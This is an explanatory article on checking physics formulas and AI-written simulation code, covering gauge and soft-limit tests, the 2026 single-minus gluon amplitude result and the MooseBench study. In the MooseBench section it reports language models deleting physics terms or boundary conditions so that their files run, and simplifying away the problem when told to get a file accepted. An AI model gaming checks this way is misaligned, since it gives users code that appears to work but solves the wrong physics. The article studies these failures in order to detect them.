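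A wrong label can also make a program look less useful than it is. A row-transfer program for the flat grid can handle a magnetic field with just an extra factor for each spin, which adds hardly any computation. Someone who believes the program relies on Pfaffians would expect it to fail once they add the field.

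## Testing a formula against physical consistency conditions

Brute-force calculation always gives a reference value for a small spin system. A new formula in particle physics may have no reference value, second expression or textbook method to compare it with. But it must still satisfy conditions that hold for every correct result in the theory, and a checker can often test these using only the formula.

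### Light scattering off a charged particle

When a photon bounces off a charged particle without spin, such as a charged pion, the particle's momentum changes from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and the photon's from $k_1$ to $k_2$. Each of these momenta is a four-vector, which combines an energy with three components of ordinary momentum, in units where the speed of light is 1. The product $a\cdot b$ of two four-vectors is the product of their energy components minus the ordinary dot product of their other components. The particle has $p_1\cdot p_1=p_2\cdot p_2=m^2$, where $m$ is its mass, and the photon has $k_1\cdot k_1=k_2\cdot k_2=0$. The vectors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ describe the light's polarisation, roughly the direction of its electric field, and satisfy $\varepsilon_1\cdot k_1=\varepsilon_2\cdot k_2=0$.

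The squared size of the amplitude gives the probability of the scattering. At lowest order in the charge $e$, the amplitude is $2e^2T$, up to a sign convention, where

$$T=\frac{(p_1\cdot\varepsilon_1)(p_2\cdot\varepsilon_2)}{p_1\cdot k_1}-\frac{(p_1\cdot\varepsilon_2)(p_2\cdot\varepsilon_1)}{p_1\cdot k_2}-\varepsilon_1\cdot\varepsilon_2$$

In the first term the particle absorbs the incoming photon and then emits the outgoing one. In the second it emits first, and in the third it does both at once.

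Suppose an AI system returns this formula with a plus sign in front of the second fraction. A numerical test will miss the error if it puts the particle at rest and uses polarisations with no energy component, which is the obvious choice. Then $p_1\cdot\varepsilon_1=p_1\cdot\varepsilon_2=0$, so both fractions vanish at every photon energy and angle. $T$ reduces to $-\varepsilon_1\cdot\varepsilon_2$, and the incorrect formula matches the correct one in every comparison.

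The error matters as soon as someone uses the formula in another frame. Let the particle and the photon approach each other with equal and opposite momenta, with energies $E$ and $\omega$, and let the photon leave at an angle $\theta$ to its original direction. If both polarisations lie in the plane of the scattering, each at right angles to its own photon, the correct formula gives

$$T=\cos\theta+\frac{\omega\sin^2\theta}{E+\omega\cos\theta}$$

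and the faulty one has a minus sign between the terms. For $\omega=E/2$ and $\theta=60°$, the values are 0.8 and 0.2, so the faulty formula makes the probability 16 times too small. At 90° the two values differ only in sign, and the probability comes out right again.

### Units, limits and exchange

Checking units comes first because it takes seconds. The polarisation vectors here are dimensionless and each fraction is one product of momenta divided by another, so all three terms are pure numbers. A formula with $(p_1\cdot k_1)^2$ in a denominator would fail the check. The check can't detect a wrong sign or a missing factor of 2, and it works only while the symbols keep their units. In the galaxy-clustering solution that had $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$, treating $x$ as a length would have exposed the mistake.

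Next, a physicist looks for a limit with a known answer. When the photon's energy is tiny compared with the particle's mass, the particle behaves like a classical charge that the light shakes back and forth. J. J. Thomson worked out how much light such a charge scatters. Its effective target area, or cross-section, is

$$\sigma=\frac{8\pi}{3}\left(\frac{e^2}{4\pi m}\right)^2$$

The amplitude $2e^2T$ reproduces Thomson's value. An amplitude twice as large would give four times that value, so checking the limit reveals a wrong overall factor. It doesn't reveal the wrong sign in our example, because the second fraction vanishes as $\omega$ goes to zero.

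Exchange symmetry does catch that sign error. Photons are identical, and an absorbed photon of momentum $k$ enters the mathematics like an emitted one of momentum $-k$. So $T$ must stay the same when we swap $\varepsilon_1$ with $\varepsilon_2$ and $k_1$ with $-k_2$. In the correct formula, the two fractions change places, signs included, but in the faulty one both fractions change sign while the third term doesn't, so $T$ changes. The test would miss a wrong sign in the third term because the swap leaves that term unchanged.

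### Lorentz and gauge invariance

Observers moving at different speeds must agree on the probability, a condition called Lorentz invariance. A formula built entirely from four-vector products satisfies this condition automatically, so the check is mostly useful for formulas written in terms of energies and angles. The checker can evaluate such a formula in two frames and compare the results.

Gauge invariance is more demanding. Adding any multiple of $k_1$ to $\varepsilon_1$ describes the same light, so it can't change the amplitude. Replacing $\varepsilon_1$ by $k_1$ must therefore give zero. In the correct formula the replacement produces

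$$p_2\cdot\varepsilon_2-\frac{(p_1\cdot\varepsilon_2)(p_2\cdot k_1)}{p_1\cdot k_2}-k_1\cdot\varepsilon_2$$

Momentum conservation, $p_1+k_1=p_2+k_2$, can be rearranged as $p_1-k_2=p_2-k_1$. Squaring both sides shows that $p_1\cdot k_2=p_2\cdot k_1$, so the fraction reduces to $p_1\cdot\varepsilon_2$. What remains is

$$(p_2-p_1-k_1)\cdot\varepsilon_2=-k_2\cdot\varepsilon_2=0$$

With the sign of the second fraction flipped, the result is instead

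$$(p_2+p_1-k_1)\cdot\varepsilon_2=2\,p_1\cdot\varepsilon_2$$

This is not zero in general, but it is zero if $\varepsilon_2$ has already been chosen so that $p_1\cdot\varepsilon_2=0$. The polarisation that isn't under test has to stay general, or the gauge test will miss the same errors as the numerical test. For amplitudes too long to simplify by hand, a program can run the same test at random points in exact arithmetic.

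The gauge test cannot detect a wrong overall factor, because it checks whether a quantity is zero, and multiplying zero by a constant still gives zero. A formula that is two or a hundred times too large therefore passes, and detecting the error requires checking the Thomson limit.

### Conservation of probability and soft particles

The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one. This implies the optical theorem, which relates the total cross-section $\sigma$ to the amplitude for the photon to pass straight through unchanged. If the particle starts at rest, the imaginary part of that amplitude must equal $2m\omega\sigma$. Our $T$ is real for these polarisations and $\sigma$ is proportional to $e^4$, so the theorem constrains $T$ only in relation to the next correction, of order $e^4$. If $T$ were too large by a factor of two and the correction were right, the two sides would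 disagree by a factor of four. The check would still miss a wrong overall sign, because $\sigma$ depends on the square of $T$.

Conservation of probability also determines how an amplitude diverges. At $p_1\cdot k_1=0$, the particle between absorption and emission has exactly the energy and momentum of a real particle. The divergent part of the amplitude must then equal the product of two smaller amplitudes, $2e\,p_1\cdot\varepsilon_1$ for absorbing a photon and $2e\,p_2\cdot\varepsilon_2$ for emitting one, divided by $(p_1+k_1)^2-m^2=2\,p_1\cdot k_1$. The result is $2e^2$ times the first fraction of $T$, as required. Real photons with nonzero energy never reach this point, so physicists run the test with complex momenta. The test fixes both fractions, including their factors, but doesn't constrain $-\varepsilon_1\cdot\varepsilon_2$, which never diverges.

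Four errors in $T$ show how unevenly the tests work:

| Error | Units | Thomson limit | Exchange | Gauge | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of second fraction flipped | missed | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Sign of third term flipped | missed | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| Both fractions doubled | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Whole formula doubled | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |

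The last condition concerns an extra particle with almost no energy, which physicists call soft. Steven Weinberg showed that the amplitude with a soft photon of momentum $k$ and polarisation $\varepsilon$ approaches the amplitude without it, multiplied by

$$S=\sum_i Q_i\,\frac{\varepsilon\cdot p_i}{p_i\cdot k}$$

where the sum runs over the other particles and $Q_i$ are their charges, with opposite signs for incoming and outgoing ones. As Larkoski, Neill and Stewart (2014), in *Soft Theorems from Effective Field Theory*, stress, this factor doesn't depend on what happens inside the collision. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by $k$ turns it into the sum of the charges, so it passes the gauge test exactly when charge is conserved. The soft theorem lets a checker test a complicated amplitude against a simpler one, though only through the terms that grow as the soft particle's energy falls.

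### An amplitude that textbooks set to zero

Gluons carry the force that holds quarks together. Each has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether its spin points along or against its motion. According to textbooks, the scattering amplitude in the simplest approximation, called tree level, is zero when exactly one gluon has minus helicity and the others have plus, except when there are only three gluons.

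The usual argument that tree amplitudes with one minus gluon vanish relies on the gauge freedom that the gauge test checks. An amplitude for $n$ gluons contains $n$ polarisation vectors, and each must pair with a momentum or with another polarisation vector. With one minus gluon, we can choose the polarisations so that all their products with each other are zero, which means each must pair with a momentum. A tree diagram contains at most $n-2$ momenta to pair with, so every diagram vanishes.

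In February 2026, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues pointed out in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that this choice sometimes requires dividing by zero. A gluon's momentum is a product of two pairs of numbers, $\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$, and the division by zero occurs if the minus gluon's $\lambda$ is proportional to another gluon's. They studied the "half-collinear" case, in which all the $\lambda$ are proportional but the $\tilde\lambda$ are not. This can't happen with real momenta in ordinary spacetime, where each pair determines the other, but it can happen with complex momenta or in Klein space, a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space.

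After they had factored out everything universal, each gluon was left with two numbers, $\omega_i$ and $x_i$. The amplitude depends only on the signs of combinations such as $[ij]=\omega_i\omega_j(x_i-x_j)$. With $\mathrm{sg}_{ij}$ for the sign of $[ij]$, the four-gluon result is

$$A_{1234}=\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}+\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}\right)$$

For five gluons there are eight terms and for six there are 32. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the physicists worked out these cases by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified the expressions for three, four, five and six gluons in one region, where the minus gluon has negative $\omega$ and all the others have positive $\omega$. This describes one gluon decaying into $n-1$ others. From the four simplified cases, the model guessed a formula for every $n$:

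$$A_{1\cdots n}=\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right)$$

The second sign in each factor compares gluon 1 with gluons 2 to $m$ taken together. In the decay region, momentum conservation makes $x_1$ the average of the other $x_i$, weighted by $\omega_i$. There, a factor is $+1$ if $x_m$ is greater than $x_{m+1}$ and the weighted average of $x_2,\dots,x_m$ is greater than $x_1$, $-1$ if both inequalities are reversed, and 0 if only one holds. The product is therefore 1, 0 or $-1$.

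An internal OpenAI model, which the company describes as a version of GPT-5.2 with extra scaffolding, then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof that Guevara and colleagues published is an ordinary mathematical argument for people to read, although OpenAI calls it a formal proof. The group spent a week checking the calculations by hand, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

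### What each test added

Four matching cases are not many, given that the pattern in the Borwein integrals held for seven and then broke. Guevara and colleagues tested the formula against several conditions, which differ widely in how much evidence they add.

Cyclic symmetry provides almost no additional check on the formula. The amplitude must stay the same when the gluon labels are cyclically permuted, but the decay region singles out gluon 1. The paper therefore uses the symmetry to define the amplitude in the regions where another gluon has that role, so the extended formula satisfies the condition by construction.

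Other identities do constrain the formula inside the region. One of them, U(1) decoupling, comes from replacing a gluon with a photon, which doesn't interact with gluons. For four gluons it requires

$$A_{1234}+A_{1342}+A_{1423}=0$$

Let the three outgoing gluons have equal $\omega$ and $x_2=3$, $x_3=1$, $x_4=0$, which makes $x_1=4/3$. In the first ordering, 3 is greater than both 1 and 4/3, 1 is greater than 0, and the average of 3 and 1 is greater than 4/3, so the amplitude is $+1$. In the second, 1 is greater than 0 but less than 4/3, so the amplitude is 0. In the third, the factors are $-1$ and $+1$, so the amplitude is $-1$. The three amplitudes sum to zero, as required.

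An error confined to the ordering of the gluons would probably break this balance in some case. But the identity relates only amplitudes with the same number of gluons, and so do the reflection symmetry and the Kleiss–Kuijf relations that the group also tested. A formula that was correct up to six gluons and too large by a factor of two from seven onwards would satisfy all of them, as would the textbook answer that the amplitudes are zero.

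The soft theorem closes that gap by connecting each $n$ to the one before. For these amplitudes it says that as $\omega_n$ goes to zero,

$$A_{1\cdots n}\;\to\;\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{sg}_{n-1,n}+\mathrm{sg}_{n1}\right)A_{1\cdots n-1}$$

By momentum conservation, the last factor of the conjectured formula is this multiplier, and the other factors are the formula for $n-1$ gluons. If an erroneous factor of two first appeared at seven gluons, the formula would fail the test there. The textbook claim that the amplitude is zero also fails, at four gluons, because the three-gluon amplitude is nonzero in the half-collinear case and the multiplier can be 1. The theorem tests only configurations in which one gluon's momentum can go to zero without changing any of the signs.

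Only the Berends–Giele recursion can show whether the formula is correct for every $n$. It builds the amplitude for $n$ gluons out of smaller pieces and is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams, so a formula that solves it is correct within the theory. The short proof considers every way to cut the list of outgoing gluons, 2 to $n$, into a left and a right part. The recursion contains two kinds of product over these cuts. At each cut, we compare the step between the gluons on either side, $x_j-x_{j+1}$, with the difference between the weighted averages of the two parts, $x_L-x_R$. The first kind of product, $V$, is nonzero only if these have opposite signs at every cut, and the second, $\bar V$, only if they have the same sign at every cut.

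Opposite signs at every cut are impossible, because of the identity

$$\sum_{j=2}^{n-1}\frac{\Omega_L\Omega_R}{\Omega}\,(x_L-x_R)(x_j-x_{j+1})=\sum_{i=2}^{n}\omega_i(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

Here $\Omega_L$ and $\Omega_R$ are the sums of $\omega$ on each side of the cut, $\Omega$ is their total and $\bar x$ is the overall average. The right side is positive unless all the $x_i$ are equal, so at least one term on the left must be positive, and $V$ vanishes. The same argument applies to every run of consecutive outgoing gluons. This leaves only one term of the recursion, $\bar V$, which is the conjectured formula in another form.

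### How the result has held up

The disputes have been about credit and significance more than correctness. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, points out in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) that people had the idea of looking at the half-collinear case, which goes back to earlier work by Edward Witten and by Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich. On its account, the model's contribution was to simplify expressions and spot the pattern. Krys, who did a PhD on such amplitudes, agrees about the original idea in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, but says that GPT-5.2 Pro also helped find the decay region, and that he could not have produced the proof without guidance. OpenAI did not release the transcripts of the gluon work, so outsiders can't check how much help the model had.

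The paper's title is easy to misread, because the textbook statement still holds for generic momenta. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) rederives the result that the amplitude is zero for more than three particles. It obtains the amplitude by multiplying a larger expression by the square of one particle's momentum, which is zero for a massless particle. The larger expression can cancel this zero only when the $\lambda$ line up. No collider could produce the half-collinear case directly.

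None of the tests above examines the assumed rule for handling zero denominators. The amplitude depends on this rule because it is nonzero only on configurations where a denominator is zero. Guevara and colleagues carried over the standard rule from ordinary spacetime and mention that others have considered different ones for Klein space. Their recursion uses the standard rule throughout, so solving it can't show that the rule is the right choice.

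Later calculations provide some support by other routes. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026) starts from particles in a curved spacetime and recovers exactly the four-gluon amplitude, although it too uses the standard rule. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) matches examples worked out in a different gauge. *$\mathcal{N}=4$ single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) extends the result to a supersymmetric theory. I think the first two are real evidence against an algebra mistake in the original, which would be unlikely to reappear in either.

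### When the conditions leave only one answer

Conditions like these can sometimes produce a formula instead of testing one. Physicists call this a bootstrap. The light-scattering amplitude is a small example. Suppose we know only that $T$ combines the three terms above with unknown coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$a\,\frac{(p_1\cdot\varepsilon_1)(p_2\cdot\varepsilon_2)}{p_1\cdot k_1}-b\,\frac{(p_1\cdot\varepsilon_2)(p_2\cdot\varepsilon_1)}{p_1\cdot k_2}-c\,\varepsilon_1\cdot\varepsilon_2$$

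Replacing $\varepsilon_1$ by $k_1$ leaves $(a-b)\,p_1\cdot\varepsilon_2+(a-c)\,k_1\cdot\varepsilon_2$. This is zero for every $\varepsilon_2$ only if $a=b=c$, and the Thomson limit then fixes their common size. These two conditions determine the whole amplitude up to an overall sign, which does not affect any probability.

But this worked only because the list of possible terms was complete. Consider adding

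$$\frac{(k_1\cdot k_2)(\varepsilon_1\cdot\varepsilon_2)-(k_1\cdot\varepsilon_2)(k_2\cdot\varepsilon_1)}{m^2}$$

with any coefficient. The new term has the right units, respects exchange symmetry, is the same for all observers and vanishes when $\varepsilon_1$ becomes $k_1$. It never blows up, so it also passes the splitting test, and it shrinks as the square of the photon's energy, so the Thomson limit doesn't notice it. A formula containing it passes every test in the table. And nature uses it, because a real pion is made of quarks that shift slightly in an electric field, and terms of this kind describe the effect. For a particle with no internal structure, we can rule the term out by requiring that the amplitude not grow with energy until probabilities exceed one. For the pion, its coefficient has to come from measurement or from the theory of quarks.

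Physical consistency conditions are necessary but usually not sufficient to establish that a formula is correct. They become sufficient only with a proven limit on the form of the answer, just as finitely many values determine a polynomial only once its degree is bounded. For three massless particles, the symmetries of spacetime allow only one form for the amplitude. He, Huang and Wen (2014) note in *Loop Corrections to Soft Theorems in Gauge Theories and Gravity* that soft theorems can be used to narrow down a guess for an unknown amplitude and, in some cases, to build the full amplitude step by step.

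The graviton version of the gluon result is such a case. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, considered one minus graviton (the quantum particle of gravity) decaying into $n-1$ plus gravitons. They made two assumptions: that a large symmetry known from other gravity amplitudes also applies here, and that the amplitude varies smoothly within a certain part of the decay region. The symmetry tells them how to add a soft graviton, and smoothness extends the result from soft gravitons to energetic ones. Starting from the three-graviton amplitude, $|[12]|$, they obtained

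$$M_{1\cdots n}=\prod_{a=1}^{n-2}\;\frac12\sum_{j}|[aj]|$$

where $j$ runs over all the other gravitons. They then derived the same formula from a recursion, without the two assumptions. The two routes are easy to compare for four gravitons. Let the outgoing ones have $\omega=1$ and $x=0$, 1 and 5. The incoming one, number 4, then has $\omega=-3$ and $x=2$. The formula gives $\tfrac12(1+5+6)\times\tfrac12(1+4+3)=24$. The recursion gives

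$$\tfrac12\big(|[12]||[34]|+|[13]||[24]|+|[14]||[23]|\big)=\tfrac12(9+15+24)=24$$

Guevara and colleagues don't know whether the symmetry still determines the answer outside the decay region. The general five-graviton amplitude has 44 terms when written out.

This time they released a transcript, and Krys quotes the prompts. A few just tell GPT-5.2 Pro to continue, while others ask for a particular kind of simplification or say how to organise the paper. One reminds it that the soft factor contains a factor of 1/2, a detail that a test of symmetry under relabelling can't catch. Another tells it to use the matrix-tree theorem, the technique that OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) credits to the model and calls "beautiful and surprising". The prompts alone don't show who thought of it first. OpenAI says that checking and writing up took most of the time between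 the two papers.

### When a correct result fails a condition

In 2025, a physicist who checked new amplitudes against the rule that one-minus tree amplitudes vanish would have rejected the gluon result. The rule was a theorem, but it depended on an assumption about the momenta that most people had stopped mentioning. A failed test is therefore a reason to check the condition's assumptions before discarding the formula.

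The soft theorem has a similar history. Tree amplitudes with well-separated particles obey both Weinberg's leading factor and a smaller correction to it. The correction would reject correct results if used to test more accurate amplitudes, which include diagrams with a closed loop, as He and colleagues showed. One-loop amplitudes with only plus gluons pass the test. Those with one minus gluon pass if that gluon is the soft one, but fail if a plus gluon is. Larkoski and colleagues trace such failures to particles that travel in the same direction. At tree level one can choose momenta that avoid this, but a loop includes every possible momentum for the particle going round it. Larkoski and colleagues also found that the correction fails at tree level if two outgoing particles become parallel as quickly as the third becomes soft.

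A failed test is stronger evidence against a formula when the theory guarantees the condition than when the condition rests on an assumed symmetry of nature. If the light-scattering formula fails the gauge test, it is wrong, because the theory that defines the amplitude guarantees gauge invariance. An assumed symmetry, however, may not hold. In 1967 David Sutherland and Martinus Veltman showed that an accepted symmetry of the strong force would almost forbid the neutral pion from decaying into two photons, but experiments had already measured a much faster decay than the symmetry allowed. Two years later Stephen Adler, and independently John Bell and Roman Jackiw, found that quantum effects break the symmetry. The corrected calculation gives the measured rate if quarks come in three colours.

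## Checking that simulation code solves the intended equations

Gauge tests and soft limits can only check formulas. Most equations in engineering, and many in physics, have no solution that can be written as a formula, so researchers solve them numerically with a simulation program. When an AI system writes the program, it may use the wrong equation or solve the right one badly.

Consider a thin rod between $x=0$ and $x=1$. Its ends stay at temperature zero, a heater supplies heat at a rate $f(x)$ along its length, and the rod loses heat to the air in proportion to its temperature $u(x)$. In suitable units, the steady temperature satisfies

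$$-u''+u=f, \qquad u(0)=u(1)=0$$

The term $-u''$ describes heat flowing along the rod, and $+u$ describes the loss to the air. Suppose an AI system writes a program that omits $+u$. The program runs and returns a smooth temperature curve that is zero at both ends and positive in between. The computed temperatures are too high, but nobody could tell that from the plot.

A checker can test whether the code contains the intended equation, whether it accurately solves the equation it contains, and whether the temperatures it returns satisfy the intended equation. A program can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so each needs its own test.

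### Reading the equation back from the code

The most direct way to find a missing term is to look for it. This is easy in MOOSE, an open-source program for engineering simulations, because users write an input file instead of a solver. The file lists the terms of the equation, the boundary conditions, the materials and the time-stepping method. Each term is a ready-made component called a kernel. For the rod, the file would list `Diffusion` for the heat flow, `Reaction` for the loss and `BodyForce` for the heater.

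MOOSE uses the finite element method, which multiplies the equation by a test function $\psi$ and integrates over the rod. Integrating the first term by parts moves one derivative from $u$ to $\psi$. If $\psi$ is zero at the ends, the result is

$$\int\psi'u'\,dx+\int\psi u\,dx-\int\psi f\,dx=0$$

The solution must satisfy this equation for every test function. Each kernel adds one of the three integrals, so a file without `Reaction` lacks the middle one and describes $-u''=f$. A reader can see this from the file without running the simulation.

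Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, automated this kind of reading. Their program looks up each kernel in a table and records which variable it acts on, what type of term it adds and with what coefficient. It does the same for boundary and initial conditions, and records whether the simulation is steady or changes with time. It then compares these records with the intended equations. The program matches variables by the terms that act on them, so their names can differ. The table covers 762 of the 766 kernels in the reference files the group used, and the comparison leaves out kernels that aren't in the table.

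The result is a number between 0 and 1, the Intent Fidelity Score:

$$\text{IFS}=1-\frac{\text{total weight of the failed checks}}{\text{total weight of all the checks}}$$

Experts chose the weights. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, because without it the file describes a different class of problem. A wrong main term has a weight of 3, a missing coupling between variables or the wrong type of boundary condition 2, a wrong value 1, and a missing source 0.7. A coefficient passes if it is within 10% of the intended one.

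In one of the group's examples, a model had to simulate how the temperature of a steel rod changes with time, but it left out the time derivative, so the simulation went straight to the final temperatures in a single step. With one check per item, the weights would be 4 for the time derivative, 3 for the heat flow, and 2 each for two boundary conditions and the initial temperature. Such a file would lose 4 of the 13 points and score about 0.69.

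The low weight for sources could hide a serious error. For a steady rod with a heater and no heat loss, the same count gives a total of 7.7 points. A file with no heater would score 0.91, above the 0.85 that Song and colleagues treat as good, even though the heater is the only reason the rod is warm. Their program may derive several checks from one item, which would change these scores, but a checker should still read the list of failed checks as well as the total.

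### How often code runs with the wrong physics

To measure how common such errors are, the group built MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation problems described in ordinary language. They cover seven areas of physics, including heat transfer, elasticity and problems that couple several effects. An expert wrote a reference input file for each problem, and the program extracted the intended equations from it.

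Three language models then wrote input files under two arrangements. In the first, a model received MOOSE's error log and tried to repair its file. In the second, a model first listed the equations, boundary conditions and coefficients in its interpretation of the request. It then wrote a file from this list and received a report of every mismatch between the list and the equations in the file. The same tool filled in routine details, such as default meshes, under both arrangements.

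| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran, score at least 0.85 | Ran, score below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | error log | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| | equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | error log | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| | equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | error log | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| | equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

The percentages refer to all 220 problems. Of the files that ran after error-log repair, about half scored below the threshold. With feedback about the equations, the proportion was still about a third. The test for having run was lenient, since a file passed if MOOSE started solving before the first error or reported no error within two seconds.

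The feedback may not account for all of the improvement, because only the second arrangement made the model write a list first. In a separate experiment without the tool for routine details, the list alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score from 0.744 to 0.800, and adding feedback raised it to 0.816. Feedback helped the other two models more. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 0.599 to 0.668 with the list, and to 0.782 when feedback was added.

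Using error logs to repair files sometimes made the physics worse, because the easiest way to remove an error is to delete the part of the file that causes it. In an elasticity problem, a model had used the right kernels for stress but had not defined the stiffness of the material. When asked to fix the file, it removed the stress kernels, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. In another problem, a model rewrote the file in response to a small mismatch in a material property and lost two of the three boundary conditions.

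Song and colleagues also told DeepSeek V4 Flash to aim for a file that MOOSE would accept, even if it had to simplify the problem. On 20 coupled problems, the number of files that ran rose from 4 to 16. One of these problems concerned carbon spreading into a hot two-dimensional steel part. The new file ran, but it described a one-dimensional line and left out the carbon.

The score doesn't cover mesh quality, solver convergence or the size of numerical errors, and it can miss coefficients inside complicated material definitions. One model set a thermal conductivity to 0.3 instead of 3, so heat spread ten times too slowly, but the plot looked plausible. Of 766 imperfect files that the models wrote without feedback, 12.5% had only errors of this sort, and their average score was 0.94. The group therefore added a separate comparison of material values. Among 176 files where this was possible,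 32 scored high for structure and low for materials.

In practice there is no expert file, so the program can only compare the code with the model's own list. If the model misinterprets the request, the list and the code may both contain the same wrong equation. Someone who knows the problem therefore has to check the list, which is much shorter than the code.

The approach also depends on software that represents equations in a recognisable form. Song and colleagues tried it on small sets of problems in four other such systems and got encouraging results. But if an AI writes a solver from scratch in Python, the equation is spread over loops and array operations, and there are no kernels to look up.

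### Refining the grid

A solver written from scratch needs a test of its behaviour. A simple program for the rod stores the temperature at equally spaced points a distance $h$ apart and approximates the second derivative by

$$u''(x)\approx\frac{u(x-h)-2u(x)+u(x+h)}{h^2}$$

For smooth curves, the error of this approximation is proportional to $h^2$ when $h$ is small, so halving the spacing should make the error four times smaller. If the exact solution is unknown, the checker can solve the problem on three or more grids, halving the spacing each time, and measure how much the answer changes. If each change is about a quarter of the one before, the program is converging at the expected rate. If the changes shrink more slowly, part of the program, often a boundary condition, may use a cruder approximation than intended.

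The same test is useful when an AI system learns an equation from data, because the learned equation can compensate for the error of the solver used in training. Suppose a quantity halves every second, and a system fits the law $x'=ax$ using the simplest solver, which multiplies $x$ by $1+a$ in each one-second step. It will find $a=-0.5$, and its output will match the data exactly. But with much smaller steps, the same law multiplies $x$ by about $e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$ each second, instead of 0.5. *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems* describes a case in which the data came from a damped oscillator. The learned law fitted the data with a common solver and a step of 1, but followed a different path when the step was a hundred times smaller. Such errors can even turn a motion that dies away into one that grows.

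Grid refinement cannot show that a program is converging to the right answer. The faulty rod program also converges, but to the temperature of a rod that loses no heat to the air.

### Choosing the answer first

The method of manufactured solutions closes this gap by starting from the answer. The checker picks a convenient curve, puts it into the intended equation and works out what heater would produce it. For $u=\sin\pi x$, the second derivative is $-\pi^2\sin\pi x$, so

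$$f=-u''+u=(\pi^2+1)\sin\pi x$$

The checker gives this $f$ to the program, which should return $\sin\pi x$ up to an error that shrinks with the grid. It doesn't matter that nobody would heat a rod this way. The exact temperature in the middle is 1, and the two programs have the following errors there:

| Spacing $h$ | Correct program | Program without the loss term | Change from the previous grid, without the loss term |
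|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.75% | 11.0% | |
| 1/20 | 0.19% | 10.4% | 0.68% |
| 1/40 | 0.047% | 10.2% | 0.17% |
| 1/80 | 0.012% | 10.1% | 0.042% |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of four with each refinement. The changes in the faulty program's answer also shrink by a factor of four, so it would pass if refinement were the only test. But its error levels off at 10.1% because it converges to $(1+1/\pi^2)\sin\pi x$.

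The choice of curve matters, just as the choice of test points does for a formula. Suppose the program omits the heat loss and also uses a conductivity that is too high by a factor of $1+1/\pi^2$, or about 10%. For $\sin\pi x$ the two errors cancel, since $-u''/\pi^2$ equals $u$ for this curve, and the program converges to the correct answer. With $\sin2\pi x$ it converges to a temperature 6.9% too low. Both curves are zero at the ends, so neither would expose a program that ignores the boundary temperatures and always uses zero. A straight line would test the boundaries, but its second derivative is zero, so it would not reveal an error in the conductivity. A good test uses a curve that involves every term and has no special relation to the equation.

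The checker must also derive $f$ from the intended equation. If an AI system derives $f$ from its own faulty code, it gets $f=\pi^2\sin\pi x$, and the faulty program passes. A computer algebra system can work out the long derivatives that arise from complicated equations. A pass shows that the solver handles the equation correctly with the settings in the test, but the test cannot catch an input error in a later run, such as typing 0.3 for a conductivity of 3.

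### Automating the numerical checks

Many people who ask an AI system for a simulation have never learned to test one. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that applies standard checks automatically. One AI agent turns the request into a specification of the region, equations, boundary conditions, initial conditions, desired outputs and tolerance. A second agent, the Judge, examines the specification before a third writes and runs the solver.

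The Judge checks that the units are consistent and that the problem is well posed, meaning that it has exactly one solution and that a small change in the data changes the solution only a little. It also checks whether the numerical method will be stable. For example, suppose a quantity decays according to $x'=-kx$. The simplest solver multiplies $x$ by $1-kh$ in each step of length $h$. If $kh$ is greater than 2, this factor is below $-1$, and the computed quantity grows in magnitude when it should decay. In a model of burning methane with 325 reactions, the fastest process was roughly ten billion times faster than the slowest. The simple solver would need extremely short steps, so the Judge rejected it in favour of one designed for such problems.

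After the run, the Judge checks conservation laws, symmetries, physical limits and the residual. Yang counted how many of 134 cases ended with a wrong answer and no warning. There were 56 without the Judge, 8 with only the checks before the run and 2 with all the checks. The 2 remaining cases involved problems with several possible solutions. For example, a column under a heavy load can buckle to either side, and a solver may converge to a state that satisfies the equations but isn't the one that occurs.

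The most informative cases are 72 tasks that 12 outside scientists contributed from their own research. The system solved 64 of them (89%), compared with 53% without the Judge. It correctly refused three that were not well posed. The rest of the 134 cases are 12 problems that Yang used to design the checks and 50 inputs that he chose for their difficulty.

These results call for caution, partly because Yang is the only author and works for the company developing the system. He acknowledges the conflict of interest and had an independent coordinator manage the 72 tasks. The error bounds also assume that the specification, which a language model writes, is correct. In a test with 20 difficult inputs, the model wrote incorrect equations for four. Yang reports in one place that the Judge caught all four, and in another that it catches 75% of such errors.

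### Testing quantum simulations

Simulations of many interacting quantum particles are especially hard to check, because the computation needed for an exact answer usually grows exponentially with the number of particles. In *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks in this field, each requiring an AI system to reproduce part of a figure from a published article. The team also built PhysVEC, a system that checks first whether a script runs and then whether its physics is right.

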